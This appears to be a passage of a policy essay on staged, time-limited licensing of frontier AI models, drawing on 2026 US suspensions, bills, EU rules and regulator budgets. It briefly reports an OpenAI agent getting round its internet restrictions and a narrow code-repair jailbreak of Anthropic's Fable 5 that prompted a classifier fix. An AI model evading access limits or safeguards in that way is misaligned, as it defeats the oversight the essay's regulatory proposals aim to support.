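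OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. In the terms used here, OpenAI suspended the activity and then allowed it again with a narrower scope.

The regulator should also keep the failed result on file for any successor built from the same base model. Suppose a flagged model in the running case has a 47% probability of being dangerous, and retraining repairs half of the dangerous models. The successor then has a 23.5% probability of being dangerous, which falls to 6.4% after one clean evaluation. A regulator that treated the successor as a new model would put the probability at 2.4% after the same evaluation.

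## Give the regulator powers, deadlines and resources

A regulator needs legal power to suspend a model or refuse to renew its permission. In the summer of 2026, US officials forced two models offline and held back the general release of a third, although no statute set out how to make such decisions. They improvised some parts of a staged regime and left out others.

### Five weeks in the summer of 2026

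President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Developers could choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help select. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under section 3(c), the order could not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

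The 30-day period was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Judging by the timings in AISI's pilot, 14 days is enough for quick automated tests and perhaps a second round, and 30 days is enough for both. Several weeks of expert work would need closer to 90 days.

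On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the directive gave no details of the concern and that officials gave only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could do the same work, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost every release in the industry.

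Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but a fault that nearly every model has is indeed weak evidence against any one of them. In the running case, suppose 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones have a narrow jailbreak. If a model has passed its evaluation, finding one raises the probability that the model is dangerous only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Officials may have had stronger evidence that they did not share.

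Access to the models returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but restoring it to this group first makes sense if the main danger is misuse by unknown users.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referring to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (the risk that they would reach people who should not have them). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

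Anthropic said it had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards. But according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, especially on access by foreign nationals.

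In late June, after a request from the government, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of individually approved customers. It made the model generally available on 9 July.

Officials finished the order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

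The table compares these decisions with what a staged regime needs.

| Decision | Criteria | Term | Reasons | Route to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Classified | Up to 30 days of government access | Officials may share test results with developers | The developer may release the model whatever the result |
| Suspension of both models, 12 June | None published | No end date announced | National security, with details only given verbally | An export licence, with no published test for getting one |
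| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | None published | No end date announced | None published | None published |
| Lifting of the controls, 30 June | None published | No review date announced | Reduced to one phrase about diversion | None needed |
| GPT-5.6 preview, late June to 9 July | None published | About two weeks, with no end date announced | None published | General release, with no published test |
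| Framework, August | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |

The government used stages and reversed its decision within three weeks. But it published no criteria, so Anthropic could not know in advance what evidence would end the suspension, and other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid a suspension. No one announced a date for another review of Fable 5.

### Licensing in secret?

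Think tanks on the right and the left reached the same conclusion about these events. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the executive order had in practice made preapproval compulsory, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the August framework "voluntary" in name only.

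Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them, because a small developer cannot prepare for a test whose rules it has never read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a left-right coalition wanted the framework published. Conner adds that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters for safety because the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

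The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that the order covers only cyber capabilities. It adds that the government would hold sensitive details of many models in one place, where attackers might look for them.

The administration defended its approach as a balance between security and innovation. IAPP quotes a White House spokeswoman who called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that security officials want more control because they fear powerful models open to everyone will strengthen the country's enemies. He doubts the recent restrictions were malicious and describes them partly as scrambles by the executive.

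Speed is the best argument for what the government did in June. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, a procedure with weeks of hearings would have left it in use throughout. But a regulator can suspend a model quickly and still set a date for retests in the same order and give written reasons within a few days.

There is also a good case for keeping the questions in the hacking test secret, but not the deadlines, the standard of proof or the right to a retest. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union, which publishes its criteria for classifying models by risk.

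Sexton thinks the larger problem is that a company's fate can depend on its relationship with the White House. The jailbreak report reached officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. He asks whether they would have issued the same directive against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, and notes that Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. Without published reasons for the directive, the suspicion that it was a punishment is hard to dispel, though none of this shows that it was.

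His remedy is to make the tiered, time-limited review described earlier mandatory for every frontier developer. Some critics fear that this would give the government a veto over new models, but he replies that the government already has one.

### Three ways to write the law

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and to information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. In general, the developer could then deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government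 missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would rely on government-licensed private auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As Sexton describes the bill, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even if the model is still in development.

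Sexton objects that a model can reach the public without anyone having to decide whether to block it. The trigger is also narrow. An auditor might not call the danger imminent even if a model has just failed its evaluation, because the harm could take months to appear.

The EU can intervene but does not require approval before a model's release. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 92 and 93, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, ask for access to the source code, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. When it asks for access, it must state its reasons and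 set a deadline. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Who reviews the model | When | What happens if the reviewer does nothing | How the government can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before release and after substantial modifications | The developer may deploy it after the deadline | By recommending changes, which the developer must generally make first |
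| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private auditors | During development and use | Release goes ahead | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or its experts | When the Commission decides to investigate | The model stays on the market | Order to restrict, withdraw or recall |

The first design comes closest to staged authorisation, because a new review follows each substantial modification. But permission has no expiry date, so a change that the developer fails to report may never be reviewed.

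### If the regulator misses its deadline

Treating a late review as permission works well for a model that is very likely to be safe. In the running case, full release of an unreviewed update with a 2% probability of danger is worth 7.8 per quarter. For a new model with a 10% probability of danger, unreviewed release is worth −1 per quarter, whereas completing the review raises the average to 6.1. The law could let modest updates go ahead when the regulator is late, but keep new models at their existing stage until the review is complete.

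Automatic permission also rewards a developer for answering questions slowly. US merger law deals with this by extending its 30-day waiting period when officials ask for more documents, and the extra time starts only once the companies have complied. The review period for an AI model could likewise start when the developer has provided all the required access, and pause whenever the developer owes the regulator an answer.

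A rule that blocks every application whose review is overdue has the opposite fault. People will blame officials for harm from a model they approved, but seldom for the benefits lost while a safe one waited. Once a model has passed its evaluation, the loss from waiting is 7.3 a quarter in the running case. Publishing a list of overdue reviews and letting developers ask a court to order a decision would put some pressure on the regulator to finish.

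By default, US law keeps an existing licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency makes its final decision on renewal, if the holder has made a "timely and sufficient" application (5 U.S.C. § 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act). The Act defines a licence to include approvals and other forms of permission, so an authorisation for a frontier model would probably count as one.

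Letting a permission continue until the regulator decides on renewal would remove much of the advantage of short terms. With a 5% quarterly chance that a safe model becomes dangerous, a clean result supports full release for only one quarter. If the regulator then took another year to decide, the model would stay in full use, with an expected loss of about 41. The regulator would again have to act to end a permission, instead of letting it expire.

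The regulator can limit the problem by defining a sufficient application as one that includes a completed evaluation. Otherwise a developer could extend its authorisation just by submitting a form on the last day. Congress can also replace the default, but section 559 requires a later law to do so expressly. For example, a statute could allow a one-month extension when the regulator is late, bar the developer from adding users during that month, and then restrict access to vetted partners again.

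In the running example, the expected loss from that extra month would be 1.0, less than the loss of 5 from disrupting users. If a dangerous model did ten times as much harm, the expected loss from the month would be 37, so the authorisation should lapse on time.

Section 558(c) also normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or withdraw the licence. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An AI law should state that one flag from an agreed evaluation is enough to trigger the safety exception, or the developer and the regulator will argue about whether it applies while the model stays in use.

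Developers had less protection in June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558 and the usual right to judicial review. The executive order gave companies no enforceable rights either. A licensing law would add burdens for developers, but it could also require the regulator to give reasons and meet deadlines, and allow developers to appeal to a court.

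### Constitutional limits on licensing

Under the First Amendment, US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, who considers First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. Ball wants lawyers to find good test cases for the argument that creating, distributing and using frontier models are protected expression.

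If courts accepted the argument in full, staged authorisation would be hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required such a board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case. Staged authorisation instead makes the developer show that a model deserves permission.

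A licence based on a model's hacking ability differs from film censorship, because the regulator is not judging ideas. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards for park permits that did not depend on what people planned to say. It still expected clear standards for officials and review by a court. An AI regulator has a stronger legal position if it tests for dangerous abilities and does not assess a model's political opinions.

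Published weights are a harder case than a hosted service because publishing is closer to speech. Courts might protect the ideas behind an algorithm but not the billions of numbers that make a particular model run. They could also decide that some uses of a model are speech but that its ability to break into computers is not. Until courts make such a distinction, a regulator should expect lawsuits over publication.

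Secret criteria are unfair, and these cases make them legally risky too. The cases also give Congress a reason to set short deadlines. Anthropic's draft bill should satisfy even the stricter rule, because the government would have to prove its case to a judge.

The regulator also needs clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency cannot rely on vague or old statutory language for decisions of great economic and political importance. A judge might therefore reject a permanent licensing scheme built on export-control powers. A law that specified the stages, the standard for renewal and the power to suspend would avoid this objection.

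### How many models could a regulator review?

CAISI is the obvious civilian candidate for the job. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, and other estimates are as low as $10 million. He wants at least $100 million a year, a figure he takes from the America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work.

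A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. Suppose a full evaluation takes eight specialists six weeks, about one person-year of work, and costs $600,000 including computing and security. Suppose also that half the regulator's budget goes on evaluations and the rest on inspections, legal work and developing new tests. If each review wrongly flags about a tenth of safe models, and each flag leads to two retests, a review takes 1.2 evaluations on average.

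| Annual budget | Full evaluations a year | Models it can review every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8 | 1 |
| $15 million | 12 | 2 |
| $100 million | 83 | 17 |

If six developers each had three models in use, quarterly renewal would require 72 reviews, about 86 evaluations and a budget of $104 million a year. With $15 million, the regulator could finish only about one review in seven. If permission were renewed automatically whenever a review was late, about six in seven renewals would be granted without a completed review, and a mandatory regime would have little effect.

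The evaluation costs are invented. The NSA, which would do the reviews under the American AI Security Act, has much greater resources than CAISI, but the NSA's specialists also have other work. Gottheimer himself says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Giving stable models longer terms would save more than speeding up the tests. If half of the 18 models changed so little that their evidence supported a one-year term, the regulator would need 54 evaluations a year and a budget of about $65 million. It could also use quick automated tests for small updates and reserve its experts for new models and doubtful results.

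Developers could fund the regulator through fees. Dividing $104 million among 18 models gives about $5.8 million each, less than the $10 million application fee in the earlier examples. The law should fix the fee and require payment whatever the result, so that the regulator does not earn more by approving models or ordering extra tests. Congress would still need to fund the first year, because the regulator has to hire experts before it can charge for their work.

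The regulator needs more than money to be independent. Sexton warns that if CAISI made the final decision, the White House could interfere, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Private auditors would be further from the president, but developers would pay them, and the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to issue an emergency order.

Whichever body is responsible, the law could separate technical findings from the decision. Specialists would publish a finding on each model, with secrets removed, and a minister or agency head who overruled it would have to explain why in writing. When a company reported a jailbreak of a rival's model, the same specialists would check whether other models had the same fault. In the Fable 5 case, a comparison with GPT-5.5 would have tested both Anthropic's defence and the suspicion of unequal treatment.

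### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, so supporters of the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for a bipartisan law on frontier models, but describes its timing and scope as uncertain with a Republican president in office.

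Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own substantive duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. The outline she released on 19 November would preserve stricter state laws, which could leave a state such as California free to try staged authorisation first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

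*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced another bill outline on the same day as Trahan's. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of AI incidents. The business group Leadership Now Project wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

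In the meantime, the administration is relying on a voluntary accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. These dates are firmer than any in the summer's decisions, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so a developer can still release a model that an auditor finds dangerous.
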